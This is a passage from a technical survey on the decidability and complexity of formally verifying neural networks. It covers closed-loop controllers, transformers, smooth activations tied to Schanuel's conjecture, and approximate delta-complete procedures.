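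This construction relies on counters that can grow without limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) keeps every number between 0 and 1 and relies on unlimited precision instead. Its network has at most four neurons per layer and simulates a Turing machine, storing the tape in the digits of a number. In ordinary binary, a ReLU network could not read the first digit, because that digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. The paper therefore uses base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a continuous function can distinguish them.

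Under this code, most points in a region of starting states do not represent valid tapes, and the simulation could behave arbitrarily from those points. The network therefore has a fourth output that turns positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0. A state counts as bad only if this output is 0, so invalid tapes cannot produce a false alarm. There is a separate dispute about whether either theorem matters for a real controller, which stores only finitely many bits.

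### Why the search finds violations but not safety

If the loop has one starting state, a program can run the loop and check whether each new state is in the bad set, which will eventually find any violation. A region of starting states contains infinitely many points, so the program has to track whole sets of states. A ReLU network turns a region with flat sides into finitely many such regions, and if the plant does the same, the program can compute exactly which states are possible after each step.

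Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general version with automata. A real number can be written in binary as an infinite string of digits. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads infinite strings and accepts those that take it through certain marked states infinitely often. Marco Sälzer and colleagues had shown that every ReLU network has a matching automaton, which reads an input and an output side by side and accepts exactly when the network maps that input to that output. If the plant has a matching automaton too, standard constructions chain the two into an automaton for k steps and restrict it to allowed starting states and bad final states. A program can check in finite time whether this automaton accepts any string. It repeats the check for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes. Plants that switch between finitely many linear modes have matching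 automata, and such plants can express the dynamics of an adaptive cruise control.

Reaching a bad state is therefore semi-decidable for these plants. The search will eventually find any violation that exists, but it never ends if the system is safe. Because the question is undecidable, there is no computable bound on how long finding a violation takes.

A better search can't fix this, because no program can confirm safety in every case where it holds. If one could, we could run it in parallel with the search for violations, and one of the two would always finish. That would make the question decidable, which it isn't. The unbounded guarantee therefore covers only unsafe systems. The search still gives partial information as it runs. If it has covered 50 steps without finding a violation, the system is safe for those 50 steps, but a collision could still occur at step 51.

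### Fixing the horizon

If we only ask about the first T steps and the plant is also piecewise linear, a verifier can chain T copies of the network and the plant and treat them as one large network that runs once. This restores a computable worst case, but a controller with 300 ReLU neurons and a horizon of ten steps gives 2³⁰⁰⁰ activation patterns, not counting any neurons for the plant.

Bournez and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on how T is written. If T is written as a row of T marks, the input grows with T and the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long, as a step-by-step record of a million-step violation would be. Unlike NP-completeness, NEXP-completeness definitely rules out a polynomial-time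 algorithm. These results hold even with four neurons per layer, so narrow networks are no easier in the worst case. Restricting networks to those that never increase the distance between two states may be more promising, because the simulation has to multiply distances by four to move along its tape. Bournez and colleagues believe this would avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but they have not proved it.

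The open-source tool VENMAS verifies loops with a fixed horizon in which the environment can react to each action in several ways. It checks specifications written in a bounded temporal logic, whose formulas combine "for every reaction of the environment" and "for some reaction" over a stated number of steps. Verifying such formulas is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known upper bound is coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. Plain safety over k steps is easier (coNP-complete), because a starting state and one path to a bad state are enough to refute it.

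VENMAS translates the question into mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable indicates whether a neuron is active. The tool can put all of the environment's reactions into one program or write a separate program for each path.

One experiment used a frozen lake, a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. The agent chooses a direction but may slip to either side of it. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. VENMAS proved that the agent avoids the holes for every horizon from 1 to 10, but showed that the agent cannot guarantee reaching the goal in a given number of steps. The ten-step proof covers all time here because the lake has only nine tiles, so if the agent could ever reach a hole, it could do so within eight steps.

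The other experiment used VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft with nine small networks of 100 hidden neurons each. Once per second it gives the pilot an instruction, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The pilot can choose between three accelerations. The plane is descending towards another aircraft, and the specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation after k seconds, for k up to 10. At the gentlest descent, 19.5 feet per second, VENMAS proved that the separation stays above 100 feet throughout. At 22.5 feet per second, it found a violation after three seconds. VerticalCAS instructed the pilot to climb each time, and the pilot complied using the weakest allowed acceleration, but the planes still came within 98 feet of each other vertically.

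At that point the planes were still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so this violation is not yet a near collision. In the steeper descents, the plane eventually recovered the required separation. The proofs cover only ten seconds of an encounter that can last 40, and only three accelerations, although a real pilot can choose values between them.

The faster way of writing the programs also differed between the experiments. On the lake, separate programs were faster, and from a horizon of six steps the single program took much longer to prove safety because its bounds had to cover several possible next tiles at once. For VerticalCAS, the bounds stayed tight, and the single program was usually faster. Three possible reactions each second produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths in ten seconds, and the method with separate programs had to go through them one by one.

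Many tools compute sets slightly larger than the exact ones. For recurrent networks in a loop, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the description of the exact set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons over all steps, so it replaces some of those neurons with a looser approximation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles physics in continuous time by bounding the controller's output, then bounding the motion until the next decision, and repeating this up to a finite horizon. If the enlarged set contains no bad states, the system is safe up to that horizon, but an overlap is inconclusive.

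### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that contains every allowed starting state and no bad state, and that the loop never leaves. To show that the loop never leaves the set, we only need to check that a single step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. Safety for all time follows by induction.

The counter program that jumps back forever has a simple invariant, which is that p is 0 or 1, c₁ is 0 and c₀ is at least 0. The loop alternates between p = 0 and p = 1, and neither line changes c₁. The step-by-step search would run forever on this program, but a verifier for single runs can check the invariant almost immediately.

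*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a car in a crosswind as an example. In each unit of time, the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is off by at most 0.25. A network takes the new sensor reading s′ and the previous reading s and returns a change in velocity. The specification requires this change to differ from s − 2s′ by less than 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

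The algebra shows why this is enough. Let p be the position, v the velocity and w the wind, and let one, two and so on primes mark later times. The car moves according to p′ = p + v + w′, and the network changes the velocity to v′ = v + s − 2s′ + e, where e is smaller than 1.25 in size. If we write the sensor values as s = p + r and s′ = p′ + r′, where r and r′ are the errors, nearly everything cancels in the next position:

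p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = (w″ − w′) + r − 2r′ + e.

Its size is less than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3. The car is therefore within 3 units of the centre of the road, and the next sensor reading is within 3.25, as the specification requires for the following step. The same argument applies at every later step.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the network meets its specification, which concerns a single run with two inputs, and the verifier Marabou can check it. The second shows that *any* controller that meets the specification keeps the car on the road. This part doesn't mention the network's weights, so a person can write it in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Daggitt and colleagues did this in four theorem provers and also proved the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. They say that automated tools for the whole loop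 would not help with the crosswind theorem, because those tools usually cover only bounded time horizons. A drawback of their approach is that the user also has to trust Vehicle, the software that translates the specification for Marabou and the theorem prover.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, reuses proofs that control engineers already have for systems with more complicated physics. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. Engineers can use it to prove that a control envelope is safe for all time. The envelope is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing between them. For a cruise control with maximum braking B and closing speed v, a natural invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance v²/(2B). The envelope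 always permits full braking, and permits any other acceleration that leaves enough room to stop after the next decision.

The remaining step is to check whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. If it does, the safety proof applies to the network. This check again concerns a single run, but it involves terms such as v² that ordinary verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate these terms with linear pieces, pass the result to an ordinary verifier and check each apparent counterexample exactly. Their method is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks, with a worst-case running time of O(2^(M + N + 2ᴵ)) for N ReLU neurons, M elementary constraints and I inputs. Verification therefore has a time bound again once someone supplies the invariant and the envelope.

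They applied this to another version of VerticalCAS, with 270 ReLU neurons per network and up to 112 constraints per question. The worst-case exponent is then about 400, but each run finished within six hours. The analysis covered encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, with between 6 and 40 seconds left, and considered each possible previous advisory separately, apart from "clear of conflict". The networks' advice is safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. It is not safe after the other six advisories, for which the tool took between three minutes and an hour and a half to find a first counterexample. It then listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe states. In one of them, the network's advice changes from climbing to descending, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

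A failed check of this kind shows that the network would take a forbidden action in some state of the invariant. This does not generally prove that the loop is unsafe, because the system may never reach that state, or the envelope may be stricter than necessary. Teuber and colleagues support their verdict on VerticalCAS with concrete near collisions. In a third case study, a network steered an airship well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

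These methods leave open how to find the invariant. In principle, a program can search for one by listing every set made up of finitely many flat-sided regions with rational corners and checking each in turn. For a ReLU network with a piecewise linear plant, each check takes finite time, so the program will find an invariant if one is on the list. But the search has no known time bound, and since no program can confirm every safe system, some loops are safe for all time but have no invariant of this form. The same limit applies to any richer family of sets that a program can list and check.

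People usually find invariants by understanding the physics. Teuber and colleagues took their invariant for collision avoidance from Jeannin and colleagues. Other researchers train a second network to represent the invariant, but Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work with guarantees for all time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings.

### Inputs of any length

Language models raise a related problem, because a specification may concern texts of any length. A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and updates its state after each one. If the state consists of D numbers with b bits each, it has at most 2^(bD) values, so the network is a finite automaton. If it accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so a search for an accepted text can stop at a computable length.

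A transformer instead looks back at the whole text at every position. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified type in which each position takes information from only the other position with the highest score. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. A verifier has to answer this question if acceptance stands for a violation. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, so the question has a computable but doubly exponential time bound.

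We can't avoid this by trying all short texts. For every n, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. The transformer accepts only a complete record of a machine counting through all 2ⁿ-bit numbers, and it uses attention to check that each stage follows from the one before. For n = 10, the record is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols long.

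The upper bound depends on this type of transformer needing only a limited number of bits per value, however long the text is. If the precision can grow without limit, there is again no time bound. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is then undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, the kind that most language models use.

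## Networks with smooth activations: termination that depends on Schanuel's conjecture

Verification can lose its time bound even without a loop or inputs of unlimited length. If a network has smooth activation functions, nobody knows whether any procedure can settle every verification question about a single run. Two common functions of this kind are the sigmoid σ and the hyperbolic tangent tanh:

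σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Neither function is linear on any interval, so a verifier can't split the problem into finitely many linear programs, as it can for ReLU networks.

### From a small network to a formula

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, use a toy network with three inputs, two ReLU neurons and one sigmoid neuron:

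f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃), f₃ = σ(f₁ − f₂), y = 4f₃.

Their query asks whether some inputs between 0 and 1 give an output y between 1 and 2. To turn it into a formula, they add a variable b for the input of each neuron and write down everything that must hold at once:

- Each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ lies between 0 and 1.
- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and b₂ = x₂ − x₃.
- f₁ equals b₁ if b₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and likewise for f₂ and b₂.
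- b₃ = f₁ − f₂ and f₃ · (exp(b₃) + 1) = exp(b₃).
- y = 4f₃ and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2.

The condition on f₃ is the definition of the sigmoid with the denominator multiplied out, so the formula needs only addition, multiplication, comparisons and the exponential function. The answer to the query is yes exactly when some real numbers satisfy every condition. Here, setting all inputs to 0 gives y = 2, so the answer is yes.

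Suppose we instead want to prove that y always stays below 2.925. The largest possible value of f₁ − f₂ is 1, so the largest output is 4e/(e + 1), or about 2.92423. The claim 4e/(e + 1) < 2.925 is equivalent to e < 117/43, which a program can check by computing digits of e until the comparison is clear. The same method works for every rational threshold, because e is irrational and so never equals the fraction it is compared with.

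We can say in advance how many digits the program needs, because e differs from any fraction with denominator q ≥ 2 by more than 1/q³. For q = 43 this is about 0.0000126, so six decimal places are enough. The time bound for this network depends on e being irrational and on fractions not approximating it too well. A larger network can combine many exponentials, and mathematicians have not proved the corresponding facts for all such combinations.

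### The equivalence with Tarski's problem

In 1951, Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements could also contain the exponential function. The true statements of this larger kind make up the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation, and Tarski's exponential function problem is whether this theory is decidable.

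Isac and colleagues prove that **verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.** NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which is 0 for negative inputs and grows logarithmically for positive ones.

Translating the toy network into a formula is half of the proof. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could decide that formula, and the same translation works for tanh and NLReLU. Isac and colleagues credit this technique to Ivanov and colleagues.

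For the other half, they assume a sound and complete verifier for these networks and use it to decide the theory. A layer can add variables and multiply them by fixed weights, but it can't multiply two variables. Logarithms get around this, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b turns multiplication into addition.

The network therefore has to supply a logarithm. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is exactly ln x. For x between 0 and 1, the query introduces two more inputs, a and b, and requires σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then:

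- a = ln x − ln(1 − x)
- 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

The sum a − 2b + NLReLU(x) simplifies to ln x. At x = ½, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of ½. With logarithms available, the query can express the product of two positive numbers, and a few extra cases cover zero and negative numbers.

The remaining obstacle is that a verifier only answers whether suitable inputs exist, while a statement in the theory may alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that it is enough to decide a related theory with exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of exp. In that theory, an algorithm can rewrite any statement using only "there exists". A query can express y = exp(1/(1 + x²)) as ln y · (x² + 1) = 1, so the verifier can decide every rewritten statement.

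This half of the proof relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not show that it is undecidable. The construction also uses inputs that range over all real numbers. Local robustness confines the inputs to a small box, so the theorem doesn't show that verifying local robustness is as hard as Tarski's problem.

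Simpler output conditions would not make the problem easier. Isac and colleagues show how to build any combination of linear conditions into the network, so that the verifier only needs to check whether one output can reach 0. For example, −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) is at least 0 exactly when u and v are both at least 0.

### Schanuel's conjecture

The best-known route to a positive answer to Tarski's problem is through a conjecture Stephen Schanuel proposed in the 1960s. The exponential function turns sums into products, which forces certain relations between its values, such as e² = (e¹)². Roughly, the conjecture is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations by coincidence.

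Schanuel's conjecture is that if β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least k of the 2k numbers β₁, …, βₖ, exp(β₁), …, exp(βₖ) are algebraically independent. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if the only sum of rational multiples of them that equals 0 is the one whose multipliers are all 0. They are algebraically independent if the only polynomial with rational coefficients that equals 0 at them is the zero polynomial.

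Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, give ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5 as an example. These are linearly independent because no product of powers of 2, 3 and 5 equals 1 unless all the exponents are 0. Their exponentials are 2, 3 and 5, which can't belong to an algebraically independent set because each solves an equation such as x − 2 = 0. If the conjecture is true, the three algebraically independent numbers it guarantees must therefore be the logarithms. The conjecture would also imply that e and π are algebraically independent, which Karimov and colleagues list as unproven.

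Mathematicians have proved some special cases. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885 covers the case where every β is algebraic, meaning that it solves a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. According to Karimov and colleagues, leading number theorists in the 1970s thought the full conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since.

Schanuel's conjecture apparently remains unproved, although AI systems proved many famous conjectures in 2026. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, still assumed it in June, and *Raising to powers on the unit circle* (2026) still presented it as a conjecture in August. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) treated Tarski's problem as open. OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in October, as Leech, Fraser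 and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026). These include Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the problem of whether an algorithm can tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. A selected index of the results, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has a section on logic and computability but lists neither Tarski's problem nor Schanuel's conjecture.

### Where the search needs the conjecture

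Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Their procedure lists true statements until it reaches either the statement in question or its negation. It derives them from a computable list of axioms together with all true statements of the form "there exist numbers such that …". The procedure therefore has to recognise every true existence statement, which, as Karimov and colleagues describe, it does as follows:

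1. **Rewrite the statement.** An algorithm turns it into the question of whether a function F has a zero, where F(x₁, …, xₙ) is a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials.
2. **List candidates.** If F has a zero, it has one that is also an isolated solution of n equations of the same kind. The program goes through all such systems of equations, along with rational approximations to possible solutions.
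3. **Confirm that a solution exists.** A standard test based on Newton's method, which improves an approximate solution step by step, can prove that an exact solution γ lies close to the approximation.
4. **Confirm that F(γ) is exactly 0.** The program can compute F(γ) to any number of decimal places, but even a million zeros don't rule out a nonzero digit further on.

The guarantee that step 4 finishes depends on Schanuel's conjecture. A simpler problem shows why. The number ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 6 is 0, but computing its digits will never prove this. Algebra does prove it, because 2 · 3/6 = 1 and so the sum equals ln 1. A program can test whether such an expression is 0 by computing digits and searching for an algebraic proof in parallel. If the expression is not 0, computing enough digits will show this. If it is 0, Schanuel's conjecture guarantees that an algebraic proof exists.

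If the conjecture is false, some expression might equal 0 by coincidence, and both searches would then run forever. The program would still never give a wrong answer, because the conjecture affects only whether it stops. The same is true of the Macintyre–Wilkie procedure.

Macintyre and Wilkie also identified a weaker conjecture that is enough for step 4. For each F and each system of equations, there is a whole number η such that F(γ) is exactly 0 whenever its absolute value is at most 1/η. Such a number exists because the system has only finitely many isolated solutions. The weak conjecture is that an algorithm can compute a suitable η. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that this conjecture holds if and only if the theory is decidable. By the theorem of Isac and colleagues, it therefore also holds if and only if verification is decidable for networks with the four activations. A counterexample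 to Schanuel's original conjecture would not show that verification is undecidable, because the weak version might still be true.

Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof with a much simpler list of axioms. The axioms are the usual rules for an ordered field, that exp is its own derivative with exp(0) = 1, and that every nonempty, bounded set a formula can define has a least upper bound. They show that if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, every statement in the theory can be proved or refuted from these axioms. A program could then decide any statement by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one of the statement or its negation. Any answer the program gives is correct even if the conjecture is false, but this proof guarantees that it always gives one only if the conjecture is true.

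### Why most queries avoid the problem

On a closed, bounded box of inputs, a verifier for smooth networks needs this machinery only if the margin is exactly 0. The halving search from the first section, together with a search for violations, eventually settles every other query.

Sensible questions can have a margin of 0. Suppose an engineer replaces every tanh neuron with a sigmoid neuron, using the identity tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, and wants to prove that the new network computes the same function as the old one. The difference between the outputs is 0 everywhere, so numerical bounds can show that it is tiny but never that it is 0. Algebra can settle this case easily, because both sides of the identity equal (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), where t = exp(z).

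### What a proof would imply about running time

A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would show that the Macintyre–Wilkie procedure always halts. The only time bound it would give is the one available for every decidable question, which is found by running the procedure and counting its steps, and so takes as long to compute as the answer.

The conjecture implies that certain numbers are not 0, but not how far from 0 they must be, which determines how many digits a program has to compute. In the toy network, the irrationality of e guaranteed that the comparison would finish, but we needed the lower bound of 1/q³ to find the number of digits. For a general network, we would need a similar lower bound on the size of F(γ) whenever it isn't 0, and we would have to calculate that bound from F and the system of equations. Number theorists have such bounds for some simpler expressions, such as sums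 of whole-number multiples of logarithms, for which Alan Baker's work in the 1960s gives explicit bounds.

Even a general bound of this kind would cover only step 4. The procedure also has to find the right system of equations and derive the statement from the axioms, and Schanuel's conjecture doesn't limit the length of either search. A time bound is known for existence statements about polynomials, which contain no exponentials. John Canny showed in 1988 that a program can decide them with a polynomial amount of memory, which implies an exponential time bound. Verification therefore has a computable worst-case time for networks whose activations are polynomials, such as x². The same is true for sigmoid networks if the specification allows a stated error, which makes the problem NP-complete.

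### One hidden layer

Exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. Ivanov and colleagues, who developed the tool Verisig for control loops with sigmoid and tanh controllers, proved this.

A change of variables shows why this is possible for the usual box of inputs. Consider the neuron σ(x/2 − y + ½), with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1. If we write t for exp(x/2), s for exp(y/2) and g for exp(½), the neuron's output becomes

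tg/(tg + s²).

The input conditions become 1/g ≤ t ≤ g and 1 ≤ s ≤ g, and only polynomials in t, s and the constant g remain. The same substitution works for any number of neurons in the layer if the weights, biases and bounds are rational, because we can choose fractions in the exponents that work for every neuron.

Tarski's algorithm then eliminates t and s, which leaves finitely many questions about whether a polynomial in g is positive, negative or 0. The number g, the square root of e, is transcendental, so no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals 0 at g. We can therefore determine the sign of each nonzero polynomial by computing enough digits of g. Explicit lower bounds on the absolute values of these polynomials at g are also known, so we can compute a limit on the running time in advance.

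The method fails for networks with a second hidden layer. The inputs to that layer are sums of sigmoids, so its neurons contain the exponential of expressions such as tg/(tg + s²). The change of variables removes the inner exponentials but not these outer ones.

### Why sine can make the problem undecidable

The sine function is also smooth, but the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and sine is undecidable, because sine's infinitely many zeros can be used to define the whole numbers. The conditions sin(p) = 0 and 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 force p to equal π, and a number x is then whole exactly when sin(px) = 0. An algorithm that decided this theory could therefore tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

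This argument multiplies p by x, which linear layers can't do. Karimov and colleagues report that the theory with addition, comparisons and sine but no multiplication is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This result covers networks with only ReLU and sine neurons. But if we add sine neurons to networks with the four activations of Isac and colleagues, the logarithm construction makes multiplication possible, so verification is undecidable whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

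That undecidability depends on unbounded inputs, because a sine wave crosses zero only finitely often on a bounded interval. Karimov and colleagues describe an unpublished proof by Macintyre and Wilkie that the theory with exponentiation, and with sine and cosine restricted to a bounded interval, is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. If the input region is bounded, the input to every neuron is bounded too, so a query about that region is decidable under the same conjecture, even if the network contains sine neurons.

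## Allowing a stated error: how tolerance yields a computable running time

For smooth networks on a bounded region, only queries with a margin of exactly 0 depend on Schanuel's conjecture. A verifier can sidestep those queries if the specification tolerates a small error δ. Suppose the network must keep f(x) above 0 for every input x in a region. An approximate verifier gives one of two answers:

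- "Safe" means that f(x) > 0 for every x in the region.
- "Within δ of a violation" means that some x in the region has f(x) ≤ δ.

The verifier's answer must be true. If the smallest value of f is above δ, only "safe" is correct, and if it is 0 or less, only "within δ" is correct. In between, both are true and the verifier may give either. It therefore never has to determine whether the minimum is above or below an exact threshold, which is enough to let us compute a running time in advance. The tolerance is a distance in the network's output, unlike the small probability of error that sampling methods allow.

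### A grid with a known number of cells

Suppose we know a Lipschitz constant L of f for the maximum norm, meaning that f changes by at most L·t when no entry of the input changes by more than t. Let the region be [0,1]^d, the set of inputs with d entries between 0 and 1. The verifier cuts this region into cubes with sides of length 2δ/L and evaluates f at the centre of each. Every point in a cube lies within δ/L of the centre, so the value of f there differs from its value at the centre by at most δ. If f is above δ at every centre, it is above 0 throughout the region, and the verifier answers "safe". Otherwise, it returns a centre where f ≤ δ, with the answer "within δ of a violation".

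This takes (L/2δ)^d evaluations. With L = 10 and δ = 0.1, that is 50^d:

- Two inputs need 2,500 evaluations.
- Five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, need about 312 million, or five minutes at a million evaluations per second.
- An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs about 10^1332.

The bound is computable for both two inputs and the image, but it is useless for the image because it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The 2ᵏ bound from case splitting grows exponentially with the number of neurons instead.

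Local robustness uses a much smaller region, which can greatly reduce the number of evaluations. If each of the 784 pixels may change by at most 0.01, the whole region fits into a single cube of side 0.02, and one evaluation is enough. Doubling the allowed change to 0.02 requires two cubes along each dimension, which raises the number of evaluations to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10^236.

The grid also needs a value for L. A simple way to get one is by taking the largest sum of absolute weights going into any neuron in each layer and multiplying these sums together. This works because ReLU never increases the distance between two points. In the two-neuron network from the first section, this gives L = 2, although the true value is 1. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) gives similar constants for sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers,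 so the method also covers smooth networks. But the product can be far too large for deep networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that robustness bounds based on products of layer norms are usually too loose to be useful. If the product gave L = 1,000 instead of 10, the grid for five inputs would grow from 312 million cells to 3 × 10¹⁸.

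### δ-complete procedures

The same idea works for general formulas over the real numbers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, start with a formula that describes a violation, with every variable confined to a bounded interval. They rewrite its inequalities as equations. For example, g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v is a new nonnegative variable. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. A procedure is δ-complete if it always stops with one of two correct answers. "Unsat" means the original formula has no solution, so no violation exists. "δ-sat" means the weakened formula has a solution. If both are true, the procedure may return either.

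Their proof that such a procedure exists uses a grid, but it also allows for the fact that a computer can only approximate functions such as exp. For a single equation f = 0, it works as follows:

1. Choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so return "δ-sat".
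4. Otherwise, the true value at every grid point is at least 3δ/8 in size. Everywhere else it is at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8, so f is never 0, and the procedure returns "unsat".

The procedure compares only rational numbers, so it never has to decide whether an expression with exponentials is exactly 0, the step that needed Schanuel's conjecture. Therefore, approximate verification of smooth networks on a bounded region is decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's problem.

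Gao and colleagues also show that the approximate problem is NP-complete for formulas with functions such as exp and sin, and in the worst case PSPACE-complete for formulas with solutions of differential equations. Both results assume a limit on how deeply a formula nests its functions, because nested exponentials can grow so fast that computing them accurately takes exponential time. Sigmoid networks avoid this problem because each layer multiplies an error by at most a known factor, so the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the network's depth.

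Interval constraint propagation, a practical procedure that Gao and colleagues analyse, avoids visiting every grid point by discarding parts of a box that can't contain a solution. For x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can discard every y above 2, since x − y² is negative there. When it can't discard anything more, it cuts the box in two, and it returns "δ-sat" once a surviving box is small enough. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes the solver dReal, which builds on this theory and also produces proofs of its answers. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the approach to statements of the form "there are values such that, for all others, …". Such statements can express the design of a controller as well as the verification of an existing one.

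If we describe a network with one equation per neuron, the weakening allows an error of δ at every neuron, and later layers can amplify these errors so that the output is off by more than δ. In a chain of ten neurons that each double their input, the output error can reach 1,023δ. A "δ-sat" answer could then refer to an input whose actual output is 1,023δ away from a violation. To keep the output error within δ, we can write the output as one nested expression or use a smaller tolerance, δ divided by the amplification factor.

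### Searching without visiting every cell

Ruan and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to decide where to evaluate next. Take the network w(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(0.3 − x) + 0.2 on the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose we only know that its Lipschitz constant is less than K = 2. At the two ends, w is 0.5 and 0.9. Since w can't change faster than K allows, it lies above the lines 0.5 − 2x and 0.9 − 2(1 − x). These lines cross at x = 0.4 and a height of −0.3, so the minimum is at least −0.3. The method evaluates w at the crossing, gets 0.3, and draws two more lines from there. They cross the old lines at x = 0.25 and x = 0.55, both at a height of 0. Evaluating w at these two points raises the lower bound to 0.125, and the smallest value seen so far is 0.25. This proves that w stays positive after only five evaluations, whereas a grid with K = 2 and δ = 0.1 would use ten.

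The search stops when the two bounds differ by at most a chosen ε. The worst case is a constant function, where no part of the interval looks better than any other, so the search has to cover the whole interval. With several inputs, the method searches over the first input and, for each value it tries, runs a full search over the rest. If a search over one input takes n evaluations, a search over d inputs can take nᵈ. The number of evaluations depends on the network's size only through K, but is still exponential in the number of inputs.

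To save time, Ruan and colleagues also suggest estimating K by taking the steepest slope between points already evaluated and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. They argue that the search still converges, but their argument covers only the limit of infinitely many evaluations. If the function is nearly flat except for a narrow dip between the evaluated points, the estimate will be far too small. The search could then stop with a lower bound above the true minimum, so only a proven value of K supports the answer "safe".

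*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a verifier that searches for both violations and proofs. Let F(x) be the score of the required label minus the highest other score. On each region, Charon uses gradient descent to look for a point x* where F is small. If F(x*) ≤ 0, it returns x* as a counterexample. Otherwise, it bounds the scores over the region. If the bounds don't prove the property, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on both parts.

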